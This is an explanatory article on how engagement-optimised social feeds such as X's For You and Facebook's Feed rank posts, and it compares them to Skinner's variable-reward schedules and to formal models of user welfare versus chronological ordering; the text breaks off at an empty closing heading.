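# Engagement-optimised ranking and variable reward in social feeds: effects on users and the case for chronological ordering

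## How feeds are ranked and what variable reward means

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter). A chronological feed, the simplest kind, shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first, without predicting how the user will react. Most large platforms now default to engagement-optimised ranking instead. Engagement is recorded behaviour on the platform, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. The ranking software estimates how likely each user is to engage with each post and sorts the posts by a score based mainly on those estimates.

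Critics say that this kind of ranking keeps people scrolling much as a slot machine keeps people playing, and many of them want chronological order back. Platforms answer that users have far more posts waiting than they can read, so some system has to choose which ones to show. The dispute draws on the engineering of ranking systems and on older research in the psychology of learning.

### From post to position

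X is the best place to see a ranking system at work because it is the only major network that publishes parts of its ranking code. The repository, x-algorithm, is on the GitHub account of xAI, the company behind the Grok language models, and covers For You, the default feed. X (2026) described the ranking sequence with its 15 May release.

When a user opens the app, the system loads their recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow, then gathers candidate posts from two components. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns the ones from followed accounts. Phoenix searches the whole network for posts from accounts the user does not follow. One half of Phoenix turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, and the other half turns every post into a list of the same length. For each post, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up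 the products, then keeps the posts with the highest totals. A stranger's post can therefore become a candidate because of what the user has reacted to before, even if no one they follow has shared it.

Filters then remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts with muted keywords, and posts that are too old.

Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, uses the user's history to estimate the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions on each surviving post. The May description lists fifteen actions. Eleven count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, clicking through to the author's profile, watching the video, expanding the photo, sharing, dwelling on the post, and following the author. The other four count against it: marking the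 post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. The network cannot compare candidates with one another while making these predictions, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch.

The system then collapses the probabilities into one number:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

The sum runs over all the actions, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

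Suppose a feed ranks posts using only two actions, a like with a weight of 1 and a reply with a weight of 10. A post from a minute ago has a 0.10 chance of getting a like from a given user and a 0.01 chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. A post from six hours ago has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.54. Engagement ranking therefore puts the older post first, while a chronological feed would put it second.

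That result depends as much on the weights as on the predictions. If a reply counted the same as a like, the new post would lead by 0.11 to 0.09. If a reply counted as one and a half likes, the two posts would tie. The company can therefore reorder everyone's feed by changing one weight, even if users' behaviour and the model's predictions stay the same.

### Whether the weights are public

The weights used to rank posts have been public since August 2026, at least for X. Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported a reading of that code by the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen, in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered 75 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us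 its algorithm* pointed out that platforms change such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

X released the new codebase on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers objected that the release did little to help anyone understand how X works. The May description still gave the scoring formula only in symbols. The 13 August release added the working values, which Antipov (2026) set out in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for the Russian site SecurityLab. The weight on viewing time below comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the same code.

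| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary sharing | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each predicted second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
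| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the worked example. With X's numbers, the six-hour-old post therefore still ranks higher, scoring 0.27 against 0.10.

Each weight in the table multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done. Soon after the release, people began to repeat the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct it. According to Antipov, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the report term needs a huge weight to have any effect. If a post has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.0001 chance of a report, the like term adds 0.05 to the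 score and the report term subtracts about 0.023. Each weight reflects both how much the company cares about an action and how rare the action is, so the weights alone don't show X's priorities.

The numbers also reflect the system at only one point in time. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes that move the system away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies.

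### What happens after the sum

In May, X described a system with "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" removed. That may be fair to the prediction model, which learns from engagement histories without hand-built inputs. It is a poor description of everything around the model. The August code makes about sixty predictions per post, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and then applies a string of adjustments with values that people chose:

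- If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the system squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
- Repeated posts by one author lose ground. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5% of it, the third 43.75%, and so on down towards a floor of 25%. These values fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ for the author's nth post.
- Out-of-network posts keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from followed accounts, which leaves original posts by followed accounts as the only ones at full value.
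- For original posts between people who follow each other, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20.
- A post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can get a lift to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.

A last step spaces out posts that resemble one another. The system picks 50 posts to show 35, since some may fail a final check for spam, violence and similar content. It also stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes. A user who refreshes within that time may see posts from the same scored pool, without a new search or new predictions.

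### Facebook's version

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a similar process for ranking Facebook's Feed. According to Meta, the system gathers posts from friends, groups and followed pages, computes thousands of signals about the user and each post, uses them to make predictions, and combines the predictions into a "relevance score". Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models. Many of their predictions are also on X's list, such as how likely the user is to comment, share, click, keep watching, hide the post or report it.

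Facebook makes some predictions that are not in X's May list. It surveys users about whether a post was "worth your time" and trains a model to predict the answer for other posts. It also predicts how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, and whether the user's reaction will encourage the page's owner to publish more. A predicted angry reaction lowers a post's position. Facebook adds recommended posts from outside the user's connections after it has ranked posts from those connections, whereas X scores both kinds together.

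The largest difference for an outsider is that Meta, unlike X, publishes no weights, so outsiders can roughly calculate the score of a post on X but not of one on Facebook. Meta sorts its models into three groups by how well they indicate value to the user, and says that the influence of each varies with the person and the post. It describes the score as a measure of "value" and treats a share as a sign that the user found a post valuable, but inferring benefit from behaviour in this way is contested.

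Facebook also has a Feeds tab that shows posts newest first, alongside ads. Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one also removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If the six-hour-old post in the worked example came from such an account, X's out-of-network discount would cut its score from 0.54 to about 0.41, still well above the new post's score, but a chronological feed would not show it at all. Any comparison between the two kinds of feed therefore mixes the effects of reordering posts and removing out-of-network ones, unless the experimenter separates them.

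### Reinforcement and its schedules

The slot-machine comparison comes from the study of reinforcement, the process by which a consequence makes the behaviour before it more frequent. For example, a rat that gets a food pellet when it presses a bar will press the bar more often. Around 1930 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner was running experiments of this kind and rewarding every press. According to Carl Cheney's foreword to Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Skinner was running short of pellets, which he made by hand, so he decided to reward only the first press after each minute had passed. He was surprised to find that the rats pressed more.

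A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. A ratio schedule rewards a response after a certain number of responses, and an interval schedule rewards the first response after a certain amount of time. In both, the number or time can be fixed or variable.

- Fixed ratio: the reward comes after a set number of responses. A café card gives every tenth coffee free.
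- Variable ratio: the reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses. A slot machine pays on some pulls, and the player cannot tell which.
- Fixed interval: the reward becomes available after a set time, and the next response collects it. A bakery puts out fresh bread on the hour, and the first visit after that gets some.
- Variable interval: the reward becomes available after an unpredictable time, and the next response collects it. Someone expecting a parcel looks in the letterbox, and looking more often does not make the parcel come sooner.

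Charles Ferster and Skinner tested these schedules and many combinations of them, mostly on pigeons pecking at a key. Their book reports more than 70,000 hours of recordings and about a quarter of a billion responses. A pen moved up one step with every peck while paper rolled past at a constant speed, so a steeper line meant faster pecking. They used no statistics and judged by eye when a bird's performance had settled, which was enough because the differences were so large.

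Macmillan's *Schedules of Reinforcement and Response Patterns* summarises the different pattern of responding that Skinner recorded under each schedule. A fixed ratio produces fast responding with a pause after each reward, while a variable ratio produces fast, steady responding with hardly any pause. On a fixed interval, the animal slows down after a reward and speeds up as the next one comes due, which produces a scalloped curve on the record. A variable interval produces a moderate, steady rate.

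Birds peck faster on a variable-ratio schedule than on a variable-interval schedule because extra pecks bring much more food. If a variable-ratio schedule rewards one peck in ten on average, a bird that pecks once every ten seconds gets about 36 rewards an hour, and a bird that pecks every second gets 360. If a variable-interval schedule instead makes a reward available about a minute after the last one was collected, and the pecks come at random moments, the slow bird gets about 51 rewards an hour and the fast bird about 59. Pecking ten times as often brings ten times the food on the first schedule and about 15% more on the second. Since both schedules are unpredictable, the high rate of pecking comes from the link between responding more and getting more, not from unpredictability alone.

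Variable-ratio rewards also matter for feeds because the behaviour they produce persists after the rewards stop. Psychologists call the decline of a behaviour once its rewards stop extinction, and the textbook chapter *Reinforcement schedules* ranks the variable ratio as the schedule most resistant to extinction, as well as the one that produces the fastest responding. One common explanation is that the animal has trouble noticing the change. If every press has always been rewarded, a single unrewarded press is a sign that something has changed. If one press in ten is rewarded at random, any twenty presses have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of all going unrewarded while the schedule is still in force, so such a run is weak evidence that the rewards have stopped. Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement* uses the same schedule to explain why gambling is so hard to give up.

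Counting responses in extinction makes behaviour trained on ratio schedules look more persistent than measuring elapsed time does, because an animal that has been responding quickly produces more responses before it stops. The patterns also carry over to people less neatly than textbooks suggest. Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules* extends the difference in response rates between ratio and interval schedules from pigeons to people without qualification, but human adults in the laboratory, who can count and follow instructions, often don't show the scallop that pigeons and rats show on a fixed interval.

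### Reward prediction error

Schedules describe what an experimenter arranges and what the animal then does. Reward prediction error belongs to theories of what goes on inside the learner. It is the reward received minus the reward expected, and in the simplest models the learner moves its expectation by some fraction of that error each time:

error = reward − expectation

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

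A waiter who expects a tip of £10 and gets £20 has a prediction error of +£10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the waiter expects £12 next time. If the tips stay at £20, the expectation rises towards £20 and the error shrinks towards zero. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule of this form in 1972. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine cells in the brains of monkeys carry such an error signal. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, stopped responding to the juice once a cue reliably came before it, and fell below their resting rate when the expected juice did not come.

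With variable rewards, the prediction errors persist. If one response in ten brings a reward of 10, the expectation settles near 1, so each win produces an error of about +9 and each miss an error of about −1. Popular accounts of "dopamine hits" rely on these persistent errors but tend to omit that they cancel out, since one win at +9 balances nine misses at −1. In this simple model, variable rewards keep surprising the learner without pushing the expectation ever higher, so a claim that they drive ever more use needs some further mechanism.

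### From newest first to ranked

Facebook was the first to move to a ranked feed. It launched News Feed in September 2006, and in October 2009 it made a ranked selection of stories the default view and moved the real-time stream to a separate view called Live Feed. In 2010 its engineers described EdgeRank, the formula it used at the time. For each interaction with a post, EdgeRank multiplied the user's closeness to the person who interacted, a weight for the type of interaction, and a recency factor that shrank with age. It then added up the results. The hundred-odd models came later, and in January 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and exchanges between friends.

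Twitter showed tweets in reverse chronological order for almost a decade. In January 2015 it began showing returning users a short digest of posts they had missed, and in February 2016 it introduced a timeline that put selected tweets at the top, which became the default within weeks. After complaints, in 2018 it let users switch back to seeing the latest tweets first. The current For You and Following tabs date from January 2023, after Musk bought the company.

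Instagram announced its switch from a newest-first feed to a ranked one in March 2016 and completed it that summer. The company said users were missing an average of 70% of the posts in their feeds, and that ranking would make sure they saw the ones they cared about most. It brought back a newest-first view in March 2022 but kept the ranked feed as the default.

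## How engagement ranking could act as a variable-reward schedule

The slot-machine argument is older than most ranked feeds. Its best-known handbook, *Hooked*, which Nir Eyal wrote with Ryan Hoover for people who build apps, came out in 2014, when Twitter and Instagram still showed posts newest first. Eyal and Hoover explain that a product forms a habit by taking the user through a cycle of four steps. A trigger, such as an email or an app icon, prompts an easy action, such as clicking on a photo. The action brings a variable reward. The user then invests something in the product, perhaps by following an account or saving a picture, which makes another cycle more likely. In the book's running example, a woman clicks on a holiday photo in her Facebook feed, lands on the image-collecting site Pinterest, and spends forty-five minutes scrolling through a mixture of striking and ordinary pictures.

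To explain the reward step, Eyal says that nobody keeps opening a fridge to see the light come on, but people would keep opening one that had a different treat inside each time. The second fridge is less predictable, but it also contains treats. A fairer test would compare it with a fridge that always held the same treat, which people would probably open quite often too. Much of the argument about feeds similarly confuses how unpredictable the reward is with how much of it there is.

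*Variable Rewards*, a post on Eyal's blog Nir and Far, has the same problem. It credits Skinner with showing that animals given unpredictable treats pressed a lever compulsively, unlike those that got the same treat every time. But predictable fixed-ratio schedules also produce fast responding, so Skinner's work doesn't show that unpredictability alone accounts for the compulsive pressing.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, used this psychology to criticise the industry in his 2016 essay *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds*, which *Fortune* (2016) reported on. He made the case at more length to British MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). He told them that a slot machine pays out after an uncertain delay and in uncertain amounts, and that "It is the randomness that creates the addiction." He saw the same pattern in opening Facebook,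 tapping its red notification box and scrolling. Apart from randomness, he argued that an endless feed removes the kind of cue to stop that an empty glass gives a drinker.

Ranking came later than other engagement features. In June 2019 Harris told the US Senate Commerce Committee that companies had begun with pull-to-refresh and infinite scroll, moved on to follower counts and likes, and only then competed on algorithms. Current accounts tend not to distinguish ranking from the earlier features. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an AFP explainer about algorithms, lists never-ending feeds, intermittent rewards and time-sensitive notifications, but an app can have all three without ranking anything.

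### Four places where rewards are unpredictable

In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues list variable-ratio rewards, missing stopping cues and algorithmic curation as separate features of apps like TikTok. Their examples of variable-ratio rewards are likes, comments and notifications. But scrolling fits the description better, because likes, comments and notifications mostly arrive when other people act, however often the user looks.

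When a user scrolls, the response is a swipe and the reward is a post the user is glad to see. Someone who swipes twice as much sees roughly twice as many good posts, as on a variable-ratio schedule. Ranking has more control here than anywhere else because it determines which posts appear and in what order, although the available posts depend on other people. Infinite scroll, which loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, removes the break that a "next page" button would give.

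A ranked feed differs from a slot machine, whose odds are the same on the hundredth pull as on the first. The feed puts its highest-scoring posts at the top, so if the scores are reasonably accurate, the odds of finding a good post fall as the user scrolls, at least until the app fetches a new batch. A user who notices this has a reason to stop early. The odds fall much less in a chronological feed, because a post's age is a poor guide to its quality, so in this respect a chronological feed is more like a slot machine than a ranked feed is.

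Opening the app to see what is new is closer to a variable-interval schedule. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish one post every five minutes, and one post in five is rewarding. Someone who opens a chronological feed once an hour finds twelve new posts, of which 2.4 on average are rewarding. Someone who opens it every five minutes finds the same 2.4 over twelve visits, and four visits in five turn up nothing good. Checking more often brings the good posts sooner but doesn't bring more of them. It has even less benefit here than on Skinner's interval schedules, where an uncollected reward delays the next one.

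Out-of-network posts can change this. Suppose that each visit instead brings ten unseen posts from across the whole network, with one in five still rewarding. One visit an hour now yields two good posts, and twelve visits yield 24. The reward now depends on how many times the user opens the app, as in a ratio schedule, rather than on how much time has passed. The extra supply causes this change, since the share of good posts is the same in both cases. Ranking finds the posts by strangers that the user will like, and without it most of that supply would be worthless.

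Likes on a user's own posts reward both checking and posting. Checking follows an interval pattern, because likes arrive when other people happen to see the post. Posting is more like a ratio schedule with rewards of different sizes, because each new post has its own chance of doing well. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* quotes Facebook's former president as saying that likes and comments were intended to give people "a little dopamine hit" so that they would contribute more. *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?* reports that people post more often when likes come at a higher rate.

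Likes come from other people, but ranking affects how many people see a post. An experiment on Twitter raised some users' likes by changing how their posts ranked. Switching to a chronological feed doesn't change how a user's own posts rank in other people's feeds, because it reorders only what that user sees.

Notifications alert users that something has arrived, often without making clear whether it is worth seeing. If users were notified only of things they wanted, they would probably check less, because they could wait for the alert. Notifications increase use when a company sends them for trivial events or to win back lapsed users. Harris gave the MPs a hypothetical example in which a site prompts someone to tag a lapsed user in a photo, then emails the lapsed user about the tag. The score that orders the feed plays no part in this, although a company can train a separate model to choose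 which alerts to send.

### How a schedule could arise without a designer

*Hooked* teaches designers to build variable rewards. Two outside critics, Harris and Ramsay Brown, alleged to KQED that Facebook and Instagram deliberately tailor the timing of such rewards. Brown's company sold app makers a service for delivering "dopamine at the right moment".

However, a reward schedule can be unpredictable without anyone designing it that way. Eyal treats email as a strong example of variable reward, yet an ordinary inbox shows messages newest first, and the unpredictability comes from the senders. Harris, who once worked on Gmail, said on the podcast Capitalisn't that its goal was not to hook people with slot-machine-like rewards.

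It is less clear how a system trained only to raise engagement would arrive at such a schedule, since the simplest way to raise engagement is to put the best posts first, not to ration them. X's network scores each post on its own, and the formula contains no term for how long the user has gone without a good one. A system built like this can't learn that a dull post now will make the user scroll further. Its feed is unpredictable because other people's posts vary and its predictions are sometimes wrong, not because someone set the odds, as a slot machine's maker does.

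Rationing could come from parts of the system other than the predictions. X's rules against repeated authors and similar posts can put a weaker post between two stronger ones, and advertisements also interrupt the feed. Companies tune such settings with A/B tests, in which they show different versions to different groups of users and keep the one with the better results, whether or not anyone knows why it did better. If a more uneven feed kept people scrolling for longer, repeated testing could lead a company to adopt one even if everyone involved thought they were only adjusting variety.

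For that to happen, several things would have to be true:

- The versions under test differ in how rewards are spaced, and not only in how many there are.
- The company judges them on whole sessions or return visits. A test that counts reactions to single posts would miss the effect.
- Users really do stay longer, or come back more, when good posts are intermittent.
- The gain is larger than what the company would get by simply showing more good posts.

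The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company that holds back good posts gives users a reason to leave.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a formal example of selection without intent. In its model, users have an impulsive side that can take over once a session has started. A company that used A/B tests to decide how many choices to offer would settle on the number that maximised time on the platform, which might not be the best number for the user. That number need not be the highest users will tolerate, because users who fear getting sucked in become more selective about staying at all.

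Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, go further and derive a slot-machine-like schedule as an optimal policy for a platform. In their model, a user wants information to make a decision, prefers to spend less time on the platform, and can leave at any moment. The platform profits from attention, so it has to offer enough useful information to attract the user without providing it all at once, after which the user would leave. One optimal policy is to show useful items at random among mostly irrelevant ones, with the same chance of a useful item arriving at every moment, however long the user has waited. Since posts go by at a constant rate, each has the same small chance of being useful, as on a variable-ratio schedule.

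In their worked example, the user has to choose between two actions that start out equally likely to be right. Under the arrangement that suits the user best, a useful item arrives after 0.11 units of time on average and points to the right action 73% of the time. The platform can hold the user longer by sending items that point to the right action 92% of the time but take 0.40 units to arrive. These items have to be rarer because the user can take in only so much information per unit of time. The user still waits for them, because staying is slightly better than leaving. An even rarer and more informative item would hold the user for longer still.

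This result contradicts the idea that maximising engagement always makes good posts more frequent, but it depends on strong assumptions. The platform is assumed to know the user's preferences perfectly and control the entire flow of information, which Hébert and Zhong describe as the state that platforms are aiming for with unlimited data and computing power. The user is assumed to be rational and to leave once the question is settled. That fits someone looking for a restaurant better than someone passing the time on a bus, who may want another funny video after a good one. A ranker that scores posts one by one also doesn't solve this optimisation problem, because its scores don't account for the trade-off between showing a good post now and prolonging the visit.

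### Reward rate and unpredictability: an illustrative comparison

Suppose a ranker moves posts the user will like up the feed, as the published systems appear to do. If a user finds 20% of the posts in a chronological feed rewarding, and those posts appear in no particular order, that feed is already an unpredictable reward schedule, averaging one reward in five posts without any ranking.

If a post is rewarding with probability p and every rewarding post is worth 1, the average reward per post is p. The variance, which measures how far outcomes spread around their average, is p(1 − p). As *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* explains, the average rises in a straight line with p, while the variance is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The table compares the chronological feed with two ranked feeds, one with 60% rewarding posts and one with 90%.

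| | Chronological | Ranked, 60% | Ranked, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding posts per 100 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Variance per post | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Average number of posts per reward | 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Chance that five posts in a row are all unrewarding | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |

Ranking raises the reward rate in both cases, but compared with the chronological feed, it makes the next post harder to predict at a 60% reward rate and easier at 90%. The two feeds are equally predictable at 80%, where the ranked feed's variance matches the chronological feed's 0.16. A perfect ranker would make every post rewarding, so the reward would be completely predictable.

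Unpredictability can also reasonably be measured by how often long losing runs end in a win, which is probably what many people have in mind when they compare feeds to slot machines. These runs are most common in the chronological feed, and each improvement in ranking makes them rarer. The chance of ten unrewarding posts in a row is about 11% in the chronological feed and 0.01% in the 60% feed. Users of the chronological feed should therefore be slower to notice when it has gone bad, according to the usual explanation of why partial reward makes behaviour persist.

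Variable reward alone is not a reason to prefer chronological order, because newest-first feeds are unpredictable too. A critic who objects to unpredictability itself might even welcome a very good ranker, since it could make rewards more consistent.

### Higher rewards and the missing end

Unlike a slot machine, a chronological feed of followed accounts has a point where the new material runs out. In *Variable Rewards*, Eyal writes that the urge to check email similarly goes away once the user has opened every message, because no mystery remains. Checking email therefore has a natural stopping place, even though its rewards are unpredictable.

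Engagement ranking can shorten some users' visits and lengthen others'. Suppose fifty posts have arrived since the user's last visit. The chronological feed contains ten rewarding posts, and the user has caught up after the fiftieth. The ranked feed, in which 60% of posts are rewarding, shows ten rewarding posts in about the first seventeen, then continues with posts from strangers. A user who came for about ten good posts scrolls two-thirds less in the ranked feed. A user who keeps scrolling as long as the next post is likely to be good stops at fifty in the chronological feed but has no reason to stop in the ranked one.

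The end point also matters less to users who follow many accounts, because they are less likely to reach it. If Instagram's users were missing most of the posts in their feeds before it introduced ranking, as the company said, many of them can't have been reaching the end. An end point also doesn't depend on chronological order, since a newest-first feed with infinite scroll can continue into last week's posts and a ranked feed could stop after thirty.

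Harris cited a soup experiment as evidence for stopping cues. As he recalled it, people whose bowls secretly refilled ate 76% more calories. However, the diners were misled about how much they had eaten, while someone scrolling can see that the feed goes on. The experiment makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't measure how much longer people scroll when a feed has no end.

### What slot machines pay

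Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply that modern slot machines pay out often. Manuali (2025), in *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, supports this point with Natasha Schüll's study of machine gambling. Older machines paid on a single line of symbols. When makers let players bet on several lines, the chance of winning on at least one rose above 50% per spin, and the machines became, by Schüll's account, five times as reinforcing. A feed in which 60% of posts are rewarding is closer to such a machine than one in which 20% are.

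Manuali treats uncertainty about rewards and a short wait for them as separate causes of addictiveness that strengthen each other. Lotteries are highly uncertain, but players wait hours or days for the result, and researchers rank lotteries among the least addictive forms of gambling. Slot machine players get a result within seconds and can then bet again. A ranked feed is similar when good posts come quickly but users can't tell whether the next one will be good. On this view, the higher reward rate makes the feed more like a slot machine.

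Many of the frequent wins on multi-line slot machines are net losses. A player who bets 50 credits across several lines and gets 25 back has lost 25, yet the machine flashes as if the player had won, and players later overestimate how often they won. Posts that people click on or stare at without being glad they did could be the equivalent in a feed. An engagement score counts these posts as successes. If they are common, a ranker that appears to raise the share of rewarding posts to 60% has instead raised the share of posts that get engagement, many of which users don't find rewarding.

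Manuali also distinguishes uncertainty about whether a reward will come from uncertainty about its size, which weakens the worked comparison because every rewarding post there was worth the same. If one rewarding post in ten is instead outstanding and worth 10, while the rest are still worth 1, the variance per post is about 2.0 in the chronological feed, 5.2 in the 60% feed and 6.9 in the 90% feed. Better ranking now makes the next post less predictable, because the user can count on something decent but never knows when an outstanding post will come. This reversal of the earlier result depends on ranking not changing the share of rewarding posts that are outstanding. The spread also still shrinks relative to the average reward, which rises as ranking improves.

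Animal evidence also suggests that unpredictability has an effect apart from the amount of reward. *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* describes an experiment in which two groups of rats pressed a lever for saccharin, a sweetener, in 55 one-hour sessions. One group got it after every twentieth press and the other after twenty presses on average, so only the predictability differed. The rats on the variable schedule later reacted 50% more strongly to a small dose of amphetamine, measured by how much they moved. This suggests a more sensitive dopamine system, but it does not show that they wanted the saccharin more.

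*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reports that rats are more attracted to a cue that food follows half the time than to one that food always follows. *What motivates gambling behavior?* adds that mammals and birds tend to choose an uncertain food source over a reliable one, sometimes even when it yields less, and that dopamine release in people with gambling problems peaks when they are equally likely to win or lose.

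If these findings carry over to feeds, the 60% feed should attract users most strongly, because it is closest to even odds. They give less reason to worry about a 90% feed. Behaviour also doesn't always increase with uncertainty. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* describes monkeys that saw a picture signalling a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice two seconds later. While they waited, they licked more as the chance of juice increased, rather than most at even odds. In people, Gunschera and colleagues found no sign that volunteers were more willing to exert effort for time on TikTok than on Netflix, though the evidence for no difference was weak.

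The reply therefore saves the comparison by basing it largely on how often and how quickly rewards come, which changes what the remedy has to do. Harris described such a remedy to the MPs as a dial. At one end, Facebook could make the feed as addictive as possible, and at the other it could show people "the more boring cat photos" from their friends' lives. Turning the dial down lowers the reward rate without necessarily making the feed more predictable. A chronological feed would work the same way, by giving people fewer good posts per swipe. Whether that leaves them better off depends on what they do with the time they get back.

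## Formal models of engagement and user welfare

Formal models can put numbers on what people gain or lose from the time they spend on a feed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform can still harm them because it can observe only what they do.

They compare this platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host is relying on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. The same inference would probably do no harm with a bowl of salad.

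### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 is reflective. It decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes into account the time that system 1 is likely to waste. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of a post to system 2 while it still wants to be there.
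- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time it takes to view one post.
- q is the chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

Whenever a post appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides.

While system 2 still wants posts, the user continues whichever system is in control. The user wants one post for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the average number of wanted posts is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each is worth v and uses up time worth W, so together they add (v − W)/(1 − q) to the user's welfare.

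Once system 2 has had enough, the user would like to leave but can't do so until a post fails to appeal to system 1. There is one unwanted post with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). These posts bring system 2 nothing and each costs W. Putting the wanted and unwanted posts together gives the expected welfare, E[S], and, for a user who visits, the expected session length in posts, E[T]:

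E[S] = max((v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare can't fall below zero because system 2 stays away when it expects a session to leave the user worse off, in which case the session length is also zero.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The user wants ten posts on average and gains 2 from each, so a visit with no unwanted posts is worth 20.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted posts | Session length | Welfare |
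|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | None, as the user quits | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.96, a visit would bring 24 unwanted posts, which would reduce the user's welfare by more than the 20 that the wanted posts add. The user breaks even at p = 20/21, or about 0.952.

Brookings' *digital addiction evidence and policy implications* reports an estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use among the participants in one experiment, or 48 minutes a day. If unwanted posts made up 31% of the session in this example, p would be about 0.82 and welfare about 15.5. The user would waste a good deal of time but still be much better off with the app than without it. The comparison is loose because the model doesn't include habits.

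### What an experiment on engagement would show

Suppose the platform raises p in steps and A/B tests each one on engagement alone. It approves two increases because sessions lengthen from 11 posts to 19 and then to 29, even though the user's welfare falls from 19 to 11 and then to 1. Only the step to 0.96 fails the test, so the platform returns to 0.95, where sessions are longest but the user is barely better off than with no feed.

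Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with zero welfare. The model could also explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. In the model, users go "cold turkey" just after the point where their sessions are longest.

Real users wouldn't all quit at once, because they have different things to do with their time. Suppose half the users have W = 1 and the other half have W = 1.5. At p = 0.9 everyone visits and sees 19 posts on average. At p = 0.95 the half with W = 1.5 stays away, and the rest see 29 posts on average. The average session has grown by about half, but total viewing has fallen from 19 posts per user to 14.5. A company that tracked how many people visit, as well as how long they stay, would have some warning of this decline.

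A well-meaning outsider faces the same difficulty as the platform. For example, a browser plug-in that reordered someone's feed based on their past activity would also favour whatever had held their attention.

In this model, the user's only defence is to quit. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) adds another by letting system 2 refuse individual recommendations, while system 1 still controls how long the user spends on anything they accept. By refusing tempting posts now, a user can teach the algorithm to recommend better ones later. The burden of fixing the feed therefore falls on the users it distracts, and how well they can do this depends on how far ahead they look.

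### When more engagement does mean more welfare

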